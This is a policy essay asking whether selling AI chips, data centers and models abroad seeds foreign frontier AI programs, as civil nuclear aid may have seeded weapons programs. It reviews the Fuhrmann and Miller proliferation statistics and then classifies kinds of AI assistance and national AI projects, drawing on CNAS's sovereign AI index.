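# Does selling AI chips and data centers abroad lead countries to build their own frontier AI, as civil nuclear aid led some to seek the bomb?

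## The argument and the background it needs

A government buys several thousand foreign AI chips for a national data center. Its engineers learn to run them, and ministries and local companies come to rely on them. Some years later, the government funds a program to train AI models as good as any in the world. Did the purchase help cause the program? Political scientists have similarly debated whether countries that accepted nuclear reactors, fuel and training for peaceful purposes became more likely to seek the bomb. Some, including Fuhrmann (2009) in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that they did.

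The AI version of that conclusion, the seeding claim, is that AI assistance makes a recipient more likely to start a frontier program than it would otherwise have been. AI assistance covers the foreign supply of chips, data centers, cloud access, models, training or engineering help, whether sold or given. A frontier program is a sustained, state-backed effort to train general-purpose models that match the world's best, under national control. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what the recipient would have done without the assistance. A country that buys chips in 2025 and funds models in 2030 might have funded them anyway, with chips from another seller, in which case the purchase explains little.

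The answer matters to sellers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that the United States should become the world's "sovereign partner of choice" and build up other countries' AI capability with American technology. Such a policy trains future competitors if the seeding claim is right. If the claim is wrong, a seller who holds back gives up money and influence without discouraging buyers from building their own frontier AI.

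### Atoms for Peace

The United States at first refused to share nuclear technology. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an official American study, concluded that atomic power and atomic bombs depended on largely the same industry, and a law passed that year all but banned nuclear exports. Peter Lavoy, a former Pentagon counterproliferation official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* that President Dwight Eisenhower gave up this policy because the Soviet Union was mastering the technology and would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear help of its own. American officials feared a propaganda defeat, above all in the developing world, if they had nothing to offer in reply.

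In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on December 8, 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the leading nuclear governments give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and electric power. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin before countries agreed on a system of worldwide inspection. The well-known bargain, peaceful technology in return for inspections and a promise not to build weapons, therefore developed later, piece by piece.

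In August 1954 Congress changed the law so that American companies could export nuclear technology and material to countries that pledged not to make weapons with them. Inspections followed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), in force from July 1957, the agency spreads the peaceful use of atomic energy, partly by training scientists, and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect any use of civil nuclear material for weapons. At first, safeguards covered only help that came through the IAEA and whatever else states asked it to inspect.

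Article II of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including material they produce themselves. In return, Article IV gives them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a share in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

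By then the technology had been spreading abroad for more than a decade. Within a year of the speech, the United States had begun training foreign scientists at its Argonne Laboratory, declassified hundreds of nuclear studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. To promote the technology, American aid officials put up a reactor diagram thirty feet high at a trade fair in New Delhi in late 1955, which nearly two million Indians attended. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the advisory committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had warned that year that without effective controls even a country like India would start making nuclear weapons once it had plutonium. Yet Washington did not enforce its own conditions strictly, and other suppliers demanded less.

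India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had sold the reactor's heavy water. In his history for the Arms Control Association, Lavoy accepts that Atoms for Peace made it easier for India and Pakistan to build the bomb, but he also credits the policy with the inspections and norms that helped detect and stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

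### Why the same plants serve both purposes

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. The most important materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and a civil power program can produce either.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in centrifuges that spin so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. It is difficult and expensive because the two kinds of atom are so similar, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls it the main barrier to a uranium bomb. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent or more, and operators can produce it with the same centrifuges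 by rearranging them.

Uranium fit for a power station is also closer to weapons grade than the percentages suggest, because most of the enrichment work is already done. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A simple count of atoms shows roughly why. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To raise the uranium-235 share to 4 percent, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. For 20 percent it must remove about 965, and for 90 percent about 992. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, so the actual calculation is more complicated.

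Plutonium barely exists in nature, but it forms in any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, and it can then be used in fresh fuel or a weapon. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a simple bomb.

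Specialists disagree about how much an ordinary power reactor adds to the danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation does not consider such reactors a major threat, because plutonium makes up only about 1 percent of their spent fuel. The political scientist Nicholas Miller mostly argues against alarm, but his *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) cites an analyst who calls the most common type of power reactor a "nuclear bomb starter kit." Specialists disagree less about enrichment and reprocessing plants, which bring a state closest to weapons-usable material. The NPT forbids neither, as *Breaking down the jargon* (Hickey 2021) points out, so a government can own both openly, under inspection, for as long as it likes without building a weapon. Researchers therefore use a separate category, sensitive nuclear assistance, for help with enriching uranium,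 separating plutonium or designing a bomb, and for transfers of large amounts of weapons-usable material.

A country can also keep using equipment after its alliance with the supplier ends. The United States gave Iran a research reactor and other peaceful nuclear help between 1957 and 1979, when the two were allies. Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that Iran ran secret reprocessing experiments from 1988 to 1992 on material irradiated in that reactor.

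### Chips, weights and "sovereign AI"

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights little by little until the model's predictions improve. Running the trained model, for example to translate a letter or write a program, doesn't change the weights and takes far less computation each time. Compute, the processing power needed for both training and running a model, comes mostly from specialized chips that operators install by the thousand in data centers.

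South Korea offers an example of the scale involved. A consortium led by the telecom company SK Telecom built a model called A.X K1 in a government-funded program. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects, records the details. The consortium trained the model's 519 billion parameters from scratch on about ten trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Training took about 73 days, using 1,024 Nvidia chips at first and 1,536 later. The project was meant partly to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models, but it used American hardware.

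A cheaper option is to adapt an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone may download, run and modify it. A government can fine-tune such a model, which means training it a little further on local data, so that it handles the national language or law better. Most countries with a model project do this, most often with Llama, from the American company Meta.

AI chips are dual-use, as centrifuges are, because the same cluster can run an imported model or train a new one. The University of Cape Town, for instance, is setting up shared servers on which African researchers will train, fine-tune and run models. But AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" uranium, enriched to 90 percent, and *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, names this as one obstacle to copying Eisenhower's bargain. The frontier also moves,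 so the definition of a frontier program includes the word "sustained". Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in twenty years, but a model that matches the world's best today will not do so for long.

Governments rarely say they are starting a frontier program. They talk instead about "sovereign AI", which can mean several things. CNAS counts as a sovereign AI project any government-backed investment in domestic compute, models or data that the government ties to national strategic interests, and by mid-2026 it had found 184 of them. The motives include security, jobs, preserving a language, and unease about depending on the United States or China. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026) distinguishes a "harder" sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a state keeps some control over its dependencies. Chile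 and Taiwan pursue sovereign AI by investing in home-grown open models, while France and Brazil build up regulators.

Most analysts regard full AI independence as out of reach. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, judge that almost no country could feasibly control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications. Stanford FSI, in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what governments want, which is the ability to act on their own choices. A government could have much of this agency without training a frontier model. It could also run a frontier program on imported chips, so the seeding claim can hold even if no country becomes fully independent.

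### Four premises and three rivals

Taken apart, the argument from nuclear history to AI has four premises.

1. Civil nuclear assistance raised the chance that a recipient would pursue nuclear weapons. Pursuit, in the nuclear datasets, means concrete steps such as a cabinet-level decision or the acquisition of technology with no other use; researchers code weaker interest as exploration.
2. It did so by building expertise and domestic constituencies, the people and institutions that stood to gain from going further.
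3. AI assistance builds the same two things.
4. In AI, these turn into a frontier program and not into further purchases.

Expertise matters in the second premise because it makes a weapons program easier to start. Scientists who have run a reactor know part of what a bomb program needs, so a threat too weak to make a government start from nothing may be enough once it has that expertise. Constituencies can strengthen the motive. Miller cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who observed that a bomb may serve the interests of particular officials whether or not it serves the country, and who named the nuclear energy establishment as one such group. A bigger program brings that establishment budgets and prestige. Miller also lists political cover as a route from energy to weapons, since a civil program gives a government an innocent reason to buy enrichment equipment. That cover affects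 whether a government that already wants a bomb gets one, so it is not one of the premises, which concern the decision to start.

AI exports could have similar effects. Engineers who have kept ten thousand chips running may believe they could train a large model. The ministry that paid for the data center, the company that operates it and the universities that use it all have reasons to ask for something bigger. The fourth premise covers what they ask for. The operator of a national data center may just want newer chips, as an electric utility that has profited from one reactor may just want another.

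The argument depends more on some premises than on others. If the first is false, AI assistance might still lead to frontier programs, but the nuclear record would give no reason to expect it. If the fourth is false, the argument fails even if the other three are true, because the skills and the lobby would lead a country to buy more from the same supplier rather than build its own frontier AI.

There are three rival views of the same facts. The first is that dependence restrains countries, because a country that relies on foreign supply is easier to watch and has more to lose from a breach with its supplier. This is Miller's explanation for why nuclear energy programs seldom led to bombs. The second is that governments build their own models because they fear being cut off. According to Stanford FSI, that fear was reinforced in 2026 when the US government blocked access to a model from the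 American company Anthropic. The third is that governments that already want an independent capability go looking for help, much as India's nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, lobbied to make India the first recipient of American nuclear material under the new export policy. All three could apply to one country at different times, if it wanted its own models from the start, held back while supply was good and went ahead once the supplier cut it off.

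## What the statistics on civil nuclear aid show

The first premise is that civil nuclear assistance made countries in general more likely to pursue the bomb. No single country's history can settle this. India and Japan both accepted foreign help, but only India built a bomb. Political scientists have therefore looked for a pattern across all countries.

The statistical studies use a table in which each row is one country in one year, such as Spain in 1964. The row records what nuclear help or equipment the country had, how rich and how threatened it was, and whether it started a weapons program. In the version Miller uses, a country drops out of the table while it is running a program, because it can't start one it already has, and returns if it gives the program up. Researchers then compare how often programs start in rows with and without help, after allowing for other differences between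 the countries.

Fuhrmann and Miller reached opposite conclusions about the danger of peaceful nuclear trade, but they counted different things, so their findings contradict each other less than it seems.

### Counting agreements

Fuhrmann's dataset covers more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received this kind of help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to acquire a bomb.

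The link between civil nuclear aid and weapons programs was strongest for countries that also faced security threats. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that countries with both nuclear help and a dangerous neighbor started more weapons programs than one would expect from the separate effects of help and danger. This fits the idea that expertise makes a program easier to start, since help should make little difference to a country that has no use for a bomb.

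The article was provocative because it included help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and he advised the United States and other large suppliers to reconsider their exports. In a later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), he separated the agreements by type. Miller reports that those related to nuclear energy were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons, so training courses and research reactors did not account for the whole result.

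Other researchers found similar links with narrower kinds of help. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that sensitive nuclear assistance, which is rare (six suppliers gave it to twelve recipients), can raise the risk of proliferation. In their introduction to a collection of articles on nuclear posture and nonproliferation, Gartzke and Kroenig cite this argument alongside Fuhrmann's, that peaceful cooperation agreements can raise the risk too. In the same collection, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they received aid on the fuel cycle, the processes that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with the fuel after use.

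These three results don't all support the same claim. If only sensitive assistance matters, a supplier can train physicists and sell reactors without much worry, as long as it withholds enrichment and reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann's advice is far more drastic. His result could even reflect the effect Kroenig found, because a country with many ordinary agreements may also have obtained a reprocessing plant. Kroenig, Christoph Bluth, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article the following year in the journal that had published it. Fuhrmann also took part in the exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

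The AI argument depends on Fuhrmann's broad claim that even ordinary civil nuclear aid makes countries more likely to seek the bomb. Chips, cloud contracts and engineering courses are mostly ordinary commerce, and few of them resemble the transfer of a bomb design. If only sensitive nuclear assistance were dangerous, the nuclear record would be a reason to worry about some special kind of AI help, but hardly about selling data centers.

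### Counting reactors

Miller counted only power reactors, in operation or under construction. He doubted that agreements were the right measure because many come to nothing. In Fuhrmann's data, more than twenty countries, including Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller also left out research reactors, which Ghana, Jamaica and Norway have all had without going on to generate nuclear electricity. He focused on power reactors because the policy question in 2017 was whether power stations would lead to weapons in the Middle East, where countries such as Egypt and Turkey already had research reactors and cooperation agreements.

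His first result is a list of the seventeen countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954, when the first power reactor began feeding a grid, and 2009. Ten of them had an energy program at some point during the pursuit, but the energy program came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

Even these five cases are not clear-cut. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it started on weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to get a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after its weapons program began. Iran started building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but during its war with Iraq it suspended that work and launched a weapons program.

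Against these five, Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programs and never pursued weapons. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys, were in dangerous regions. The count is a little high, because seven of the countries inherited their reactors when a larger state broke up, so Czechoslovakia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia are all counted, and another four never finished a reactor. The other 17 built and ran their own reactors without pursuing a bomb, which is still more than three times the five countries whose energy programs came first.

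Such a list doesn't show how often countries without reactors started weapons programs. Miller made that comparison using the country-year table for 1954 to 2000. He reports the annual rates and the number of rows, and multiplying them gives the number of program starts.

| | Country-years | Program starts | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
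| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

If only operating reactors are counted, countries that had them started weapons programs slightly less often than countries that didn't. If reactors under construction are counted too, countries with an energy program started weapons programs at two and a half times the rate of countries without one, 0.51 percent a year compared with 0.20 percent. Over 25 years, if those rates hold steady, they add up to chances of about 12 percent and 5 percent.

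The higher rate has a p-value of 0.10, meaning that if energy programs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually require one in twenty or less before calling a result significant.

Countries that build reactors also differ from other countries in ways that might matter more than the reactors. They tend to be richer and more industrial, and a country with steelworks and a large electricity grid is better able to make a bomb whether or not it has a nuclear power station. To separate the effect of energy programs from these differences, Miller ran nine regressions, combining three measures of an energy program (any reactor operating or under construction, any reactor operating, and the number operating) with three sets of controls. The first set controlled only for the passage of time, the second for industrial capacity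 and income per person, and the third for political factors (type of regime, openness to trade, rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies). The estimated effect of energy programs was negative in seven of the nine regressions, but he could not distinguish it from zero in any of them at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

The strongest hint that energy programs encourage weapons programs came from the broadest measure, in a regression that controlled only for time (p = 0.09). With controls for industry and income, the effect shrank to an odds ratio of 1.4, meaning that a country with an energy program had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program in a given year than a similar country without one. Industrial capacity had an odds ratio of 7.24 in the same regression.

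Miller deliberately left some obvious variables out of these regressions, such as cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and the country's number of nuclear specialists, because an energy program might lead to weapons through them. For example, if reactors make weapons more likely by training engineers, comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would hide that effect. Leaving these variables out made the test easier for the theory to pass, but the results still didn't support it.

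One of the controls he did include may have absorbed a little of the effect he was looking for. It measures industrial capacity partly by electricity production, which a nuclear power station adds to. The loss is probably small, since the measure is a yes or no that also depends on steel.

### Fifteen program starts

Fuhrmann's 2,000 agreements and Miller's 6,198 country-years suggest a great deal of data. But the amount of help is only half of what these studies need. They also need weapons programs, and Miller's table contains just fifteen program starts. Four of them fall in rows with a reactor operating or under construction. (His list of countries whose energy program came first has five names. The difference may come from his practice of pairing each year's reactors with the next year's weapons decisions, which would exclude a country that began both at nearly the same time.)

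Four starts are weak evidence of a link, as a rough calculation shows. Rows with an energy program make up about an eighth of the table, so if the fifteen starts were spread at random, about two would fall in those rows. The chance of four or more falling there is about one in nine. For five or more, the chance is about one in thirty, so with just one more start in those rows, researchers would have reported a significant link between nuclear energy and the bomb. Without Iran, three of fourteen starts fall in those rows, and the chance of three or more is about one in four.

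Miller himself reran the test without Iran, and the p-value rose from 0.09 to 0.26. Excluding Iran also lowers the raw annual rate by about a quarter, from 0.51 percent to about 0.38 percent.

Whether Iran belongs in the count depends on how one thinks peaceful aid works. Miller considers it a doubtful case because its energy program was dormant when the weapons program began. He is right to doubt it if energy programs matter because an active industry lobbies for more. But if they matter because they leave behind trained people and useful equipment, Iran may be quite a good case, even with a half-built power station and a war under way. Its secret reprocessing experiments, for example, used its old American research reactor. The statistics can't be used to determine which explanation is right, but the p-value depends on whether Iran is counted.

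Small numbers also limit Miller's case. If operating reactors made no difference, we would expect between one and two program starts in the rows with an operating reactor, and there was one. Even zero starts would happen by chance more than one time in five, so simply comparing the rates in this table could not have shown that operating reactors hold countries back, however strong the effect. The lower rate of 0.17 percent is therefore not evidence of restraint.

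Miller acknowledges the problem. He argues that it would be serious if his estimates were large and positive but uncertain, since more data might then confirm them, whereas most are small and negative. This is a fair answer to the claim that nuclear energy greatly raises the odds of seeking the bomb, but a weaker one to the claim that it raises them modestly. With only four program starts in the energy group, the true value behind his odds ratio of 1.4 could plausibly be anywhere from one-half to four. A doubling of a country's odds of seeking a bomb would matter a great deal to a supplier, and could easily go undetected in this table.

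Another reason to distrust any single result in this field, positive or negative, is that quantitative researchers have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of proliferation, according to a 2016 article by Mark Bell that Miller cites. That is about two predictors for every program start in Miller's table. Thirty useless variables, each tested once at the usual threshold, would produce one or two "significant" findings by luck, and researchers normally test a variable more than once, in different combinations. The predictors also overlap, since rich countries tend to be industrial and to have many engineers and agreements.

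Miller argues that his null result is notable in a field where researchers find positive ones so readily, and he did look hard for a positive one. He added his controls one at a time, in 24 further regressions, and found a significant link between nuclear energy and the pursuit of weapons in only one, which disappeared when he added industrial capacity. He also tried two other scholars' lists of weapons programs, looked at exploration instead of pursuit, and looked at only the years after 1968. None of this changed the result much. But most of these checks reuse the same few countries, so they can show that the result doesn't depend on one researcher's definitions, but they don't add much evidence.

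The same weakness appears in the statistics on which countries finish a bomb. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear aid were more likely both to start weapons programs and to acquire weapons. But in Miller's data, of the nine countries that had an energy program when their weapons effort ended or succeeded, four (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa) got the bomb, or 44 percent. Of the eight without an energy program, three (China, Israel and North Korea) did, or 37.5 percent.

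North Korea could go in either group. An international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002, under a deal to freeze the country's plutonium program, and stopped the next year. If that counts as an energy program, the rates become 50 percent for countries with an energy program and about 29 percent for those without. That gap is much wider but still not statistically significant. If we instead use another scholar's list of weapons programs and count North Korea as having no energy program, countries without one did better, by 60 percent to 50. The seeding claim is about the decision to start a program, so the AI argument is only slightly weaker if this part of Fuhrmann's finding is wrong.

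### How both can be right

Fuhrmann and Miller both study peaceful nuclear activity, but their measures classify some of the most important countries differently. Miller lists seven countries that pursued weapons without any energy program: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. All but China and Israel are also among the countries Miller identifies as having signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever beginning a reactor. A study of reactors would count these five as seeking the bomb without the supposed cause, but if the study measured agreements instead, the cause would be present in any country that signed before seeking the bomb. Miller's list doesn't give the dates, so it doesn't show how many of the five signed first. With only fifteen program starts in the table, reclassifying two or three would be enough to change a result.

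Israel also fell outside the energy count, even though it secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s. That help was the kind of sensitive assistance Kroenig studied. The Canadian reactor behind India's first device was a research reactor, a type Miller deliberately excludes. He includes India in his group of five because it had also begun building power reactors.

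So peaceful aid in Fuhrmann's sense could raise the risk of proliferation while power stations do not. Miller accepts this, and notes that a broad test of whether nuclear know-how is correlated with weapons would be nearly a tautology, since nobody can build a bomb without some nuclear knowledge. This objection somewhat weakens the finding that aid leads to acquisition, but it applies less to the finding that aid leads to pursuit, because a government can decide to seek a bomb long before it knows how to make one.

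These results still fit poorly with the seeding theory. A power station brings far more engineers, contracts and officials than a typical cooperation agreement. If aid works by building expertise and political support, the largest transfers should have the largest effects. Instead, the link with seeking the bomb appears for agreements, some of which led to no actual cooperation, and weakens for power reactors.

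Miller answers that dependence most restrains countries with large energy programs, and that this cancels out the technical advantage. If so, the second premise, that aid builds expertise and constituencies, could be correct even though power reactors have no net effect on proliferation.

Another explanation would weaken Fuhrmann's argument. Signing an agreement costs little, so a government with a vague interest in nuclear weapons can sign many. The number of agreements may therefore partly measure how interested a government already was. A power station costs so much that governments usually need a stronger reason than vague interest to build one.

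Civil nuclear aid may also help countries gain the ability to build a bomb quickly without pursuing one, an effect that neither study would detect. According to data by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach that Miller cites, 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of these had energy programs. Some governments stop there on purpose, because being able to build a bomb quickly brings influence without the penalties for having one. Miller concedes that this could be a weak form of proliferation. A study that looks only for pursuit will record most of these countries as cases where nothing happened. The definition of the seeding claim would likewise not count a country that had the chips and engineers to start a frontier program at short notice but chose not to.

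### Aid to countries that already wanted the bomb

In many cases, governments may have wanted a bomb before they received aid, not after, as the comparison has assumed so far. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for peaceful nuclear help. Economists call this reverse causation, and it would create a strong correlation between aid and weapons programs even if aid never led any government to seek a bomb.

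The order of events in Miller's lists shows that this is a real danger. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they started on weapons. Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia explored the idea of a bomb without pursuing it, and only Romania had launched its energy program beforehand. Sweden set up its program in the late 1940s expressly to lay a foundation for weapons.

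Miller leaves a one-year gap between the reactors in his table and the weapons decisions he matches with them, so that he doesn't treat a reactor begun after a weapons program as its cause. The gap doesn't help much when a government prepares for years before it formally decides. Suppose a prime minister privately decides to keep the nuclear option open, spends six years collecting research agreements and training places, and only then takes the matter to the cabinet. The table dates pursuit from the cabinet's decision, so this country looks the same as one that had no interest in weapons until foreign help made them tempting.

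The problem is probably worst for sensitive assistance, because a government that wants a bomb is most likely to request the help that is most obviously useful for making one. Miller observes that enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to justify economically in a country with a small nuclear energy program. A government that asks for one may therefore already want weapons. IAEA projects on the fuel cycle raise a similar doubt, since member states propose them. Research training would make a better test, because many countries have innocent reasons to want it.

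Fuhrmann's own research on suppliers partly answers this criticism. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he used the same agreements to study why governments give nuclear help, and found that they do it to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies and, where the supplier is a democracy, to support other democracies. If the supplier's strategy decides who gets help, the recipient's hidden ambitions have less influence, and reverse causation is less of a concern.

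But the same finding means the correlation could mislead in another way. A country that shares an enemy with a great power may want a bomb and receive reactors because of that enemy, even if the reactors have no effect on whether it wants a bomb. This would also produce Fuhrmann's interaction, in which aid seems to matter most for threatened countries. Aid to allies could bias the correlation in the opposite direction. An ally protected by a nuclear power has less need for its own weapons, so aid to such countries would make assistance look safer than it is. Researchers can control for recorded disputes and formal alliances, but not very well for how frightened a government was.

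Suppliers' choices could also have distorted Miller's result. If the United States and others refused power reactors to the most dangerous applicants, reactors would end up mainly in safe countries and look harmless. Miller finds few signs of this. Outsiders tried to stop power reactors in Libya and Iran, both of which had already begun weapons programs, and succeeded only in Libya. Countries with energy programs may also have been easier to pressure. They more often had nuclear-armed allies, but they traded less relative to the size of their economies and were less likely to receive American economic or military aid. Miller doesn't claim to have ruled out these biases. Doing so would require assigning reactors to countries at random, which nobody could do.

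The evidence for the first premise is weakest for ordinary peaceful trade, the kind that matters most to the AI argument. Researchers have linked sensitive and fuel-cycle help to proliferation, but ambitious governments seek out those kinds of help. For ordinary peaceful trade, Fuhrmann found a broad correlation, which may well reflect a real effect in threatened countries, while Miller did not find one for the biggest and most visible transfers. Someone who already believed that AI exports lead to frontier programs could reasonably take some encouragement from Fuhrmann, but the nuclear record would not be enough to persuade anyone else.

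More recent research examines the market for nuclear aid rather than the aid itself. Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, argued in 2019 that competition among suppliers is the key to when nuclear weapons spread, because sellers competing for business will offer technology that makes a bomb easier to build. Intense competition in the free market that emerged in the 1950s played a key role in India's program. By the 1970s other countries seemed likely to follow, but fewer did than people feared. Miller cites Gheorghe's work and another study as evidence that the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that agrees on common conditions of sale, reduced the danger.

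If this is right, the same reactor could have carried more risk in 1958 than in 1998, because a buyer in 1958 could more easily find a seller who didn't ask what it was for. The average effect of aid over half a century would then cover two quite different markets, and anyone applying it to AI would first have to decide which one the chip trade resembles.

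## What counts as AI assistance and as a frontier program

Fuhrmann and Miller disagreed partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted reactors. A study of AI could go wrong in the same way if it treated every chip sale as assistance and every national chatbot as a frontier program. Researchers need to define these categories before they look at the results.

### Ranking assistance by what the recipient controls

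The weakest kind of assistance is access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers and receives the answers. The customer never holds the model, and the developer can close the account within a day. In the strongest kind, a foreign company's engineers work with local ones to train a new model.

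| Kind of assistance | What the recipient controls | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Its own questions and data | Cut off or change the model at any time |
| Foreign-run data center | Where its data stays and which jobs it runs | Stop operating the machines |
| Owned chips | Everything the chips run, including training | Refuse repairs and newer chips |
| Open-weight model | A permanent copy that it can modify | Keep the next version closed |
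| Joint training of a model | Experience of training and perhaps the weights | Hold back its best methods or withdraw its staff |

This ranking doesn't depend on price. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which CNAS lists at $3.54 billion, has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates them. Meta's Llama model is free to download but ranks higher because Meta can't take the copies back.

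The ranking of owned chips relative to open-weight models is the most debatable. Chips eventually need replacing and model weights don't, but a government that runs a downloaded model on rented machines may have less control than one that owns its chips. Many deals also combine several kinds of help. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI markets its models to foreign governments together with hardware that the buyer hosts itself. Recording each kind of help separately is therefore safer than giving each country a single score.

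Joint training is the nearest AI equivalent of sensitive nuclear assistance. For example, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support to Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, according to CNAS, and the model reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base model. As with sensitive nuclear assistance, it is unclear whether the help leads a country to start a program, because a government that asks for help training a model already wants one.

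### Ranking what countries do with it

| Outcome | What the country does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Runs AI on machines inside its borders | Abu Dhabi's government cloud |
| Fine-tuning | Adapts an open-weight model | Greece's Krikri, based on Llama |
| Small from-scratch model | Trains new weights, well below the frontier | Switzerland's Apertus |
| Frontier program | Keeps trying to match the world's best models | No clear case in CNAS's index |

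A national model need not be trained from scratch. Chile's Latam-GPT and Taiwan's TAIDE were both adapted from Llama, and K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, is built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Even models trained from scratch can rely on a good deal of outside help. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's successor to A.X K1, the Korean model in the background section. SK Telecom trained the new model's weights from scratch, but most of the English web text came from a collection published by Nvidia, and open-source models helped write some of the other training data. In another Korean model, Solar Open 2, about 2.3 percent of the parameters started from values in the developer's previous model (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). A strict definition of "from scratch" might exclude Solar Open 2, but reusing those values added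 no new dependence on anyone else.

The line between a frontier program and lesser efforts matters most, because the seeding claim is that aid leads countries to cross it. Nuclear researchers code a country as pursuing a bomb before it has one, so it would be unfair to require a finished frontier model before counting a frontier program. But if ambition were enough, several countries would already count. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the CNAS index, lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as pursuing from-scratch models aimed at the frontier (Chavez 2026).

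A compromise based on the nuclear datasets would count a declared aim without the means as exploration. Pursuit would begin when a government commits roughly as much money and compute as the leading developers use. By that rule, the four countries are exploring, unless one has committed far more compute than its published models suggest.

### What CNAS counts

The best available list of national projects is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). Under its rules, government backing requires both a document, such as a contract or a law, and a contribution, such as money, land or computing time, so a minister's praise alone doesn't count.

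The thresholds are low so that poorer countries aren't left out. If a project's budget has been disclosed, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or data project. If it hasn't, the researchers use the hardware or the size of the model to judge whether the project qualifies. Computing facilities must be in the country or its region, and the project must have been announced or become active since December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT.

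By June 2026, CNAS had found 184 projects in 67 countries. Infrastructure made up 59 percent of them, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80 percent of the projects that governments added in the first half of 2026. Most of the countries are doing little, and 40 percent have only one project. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed money, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

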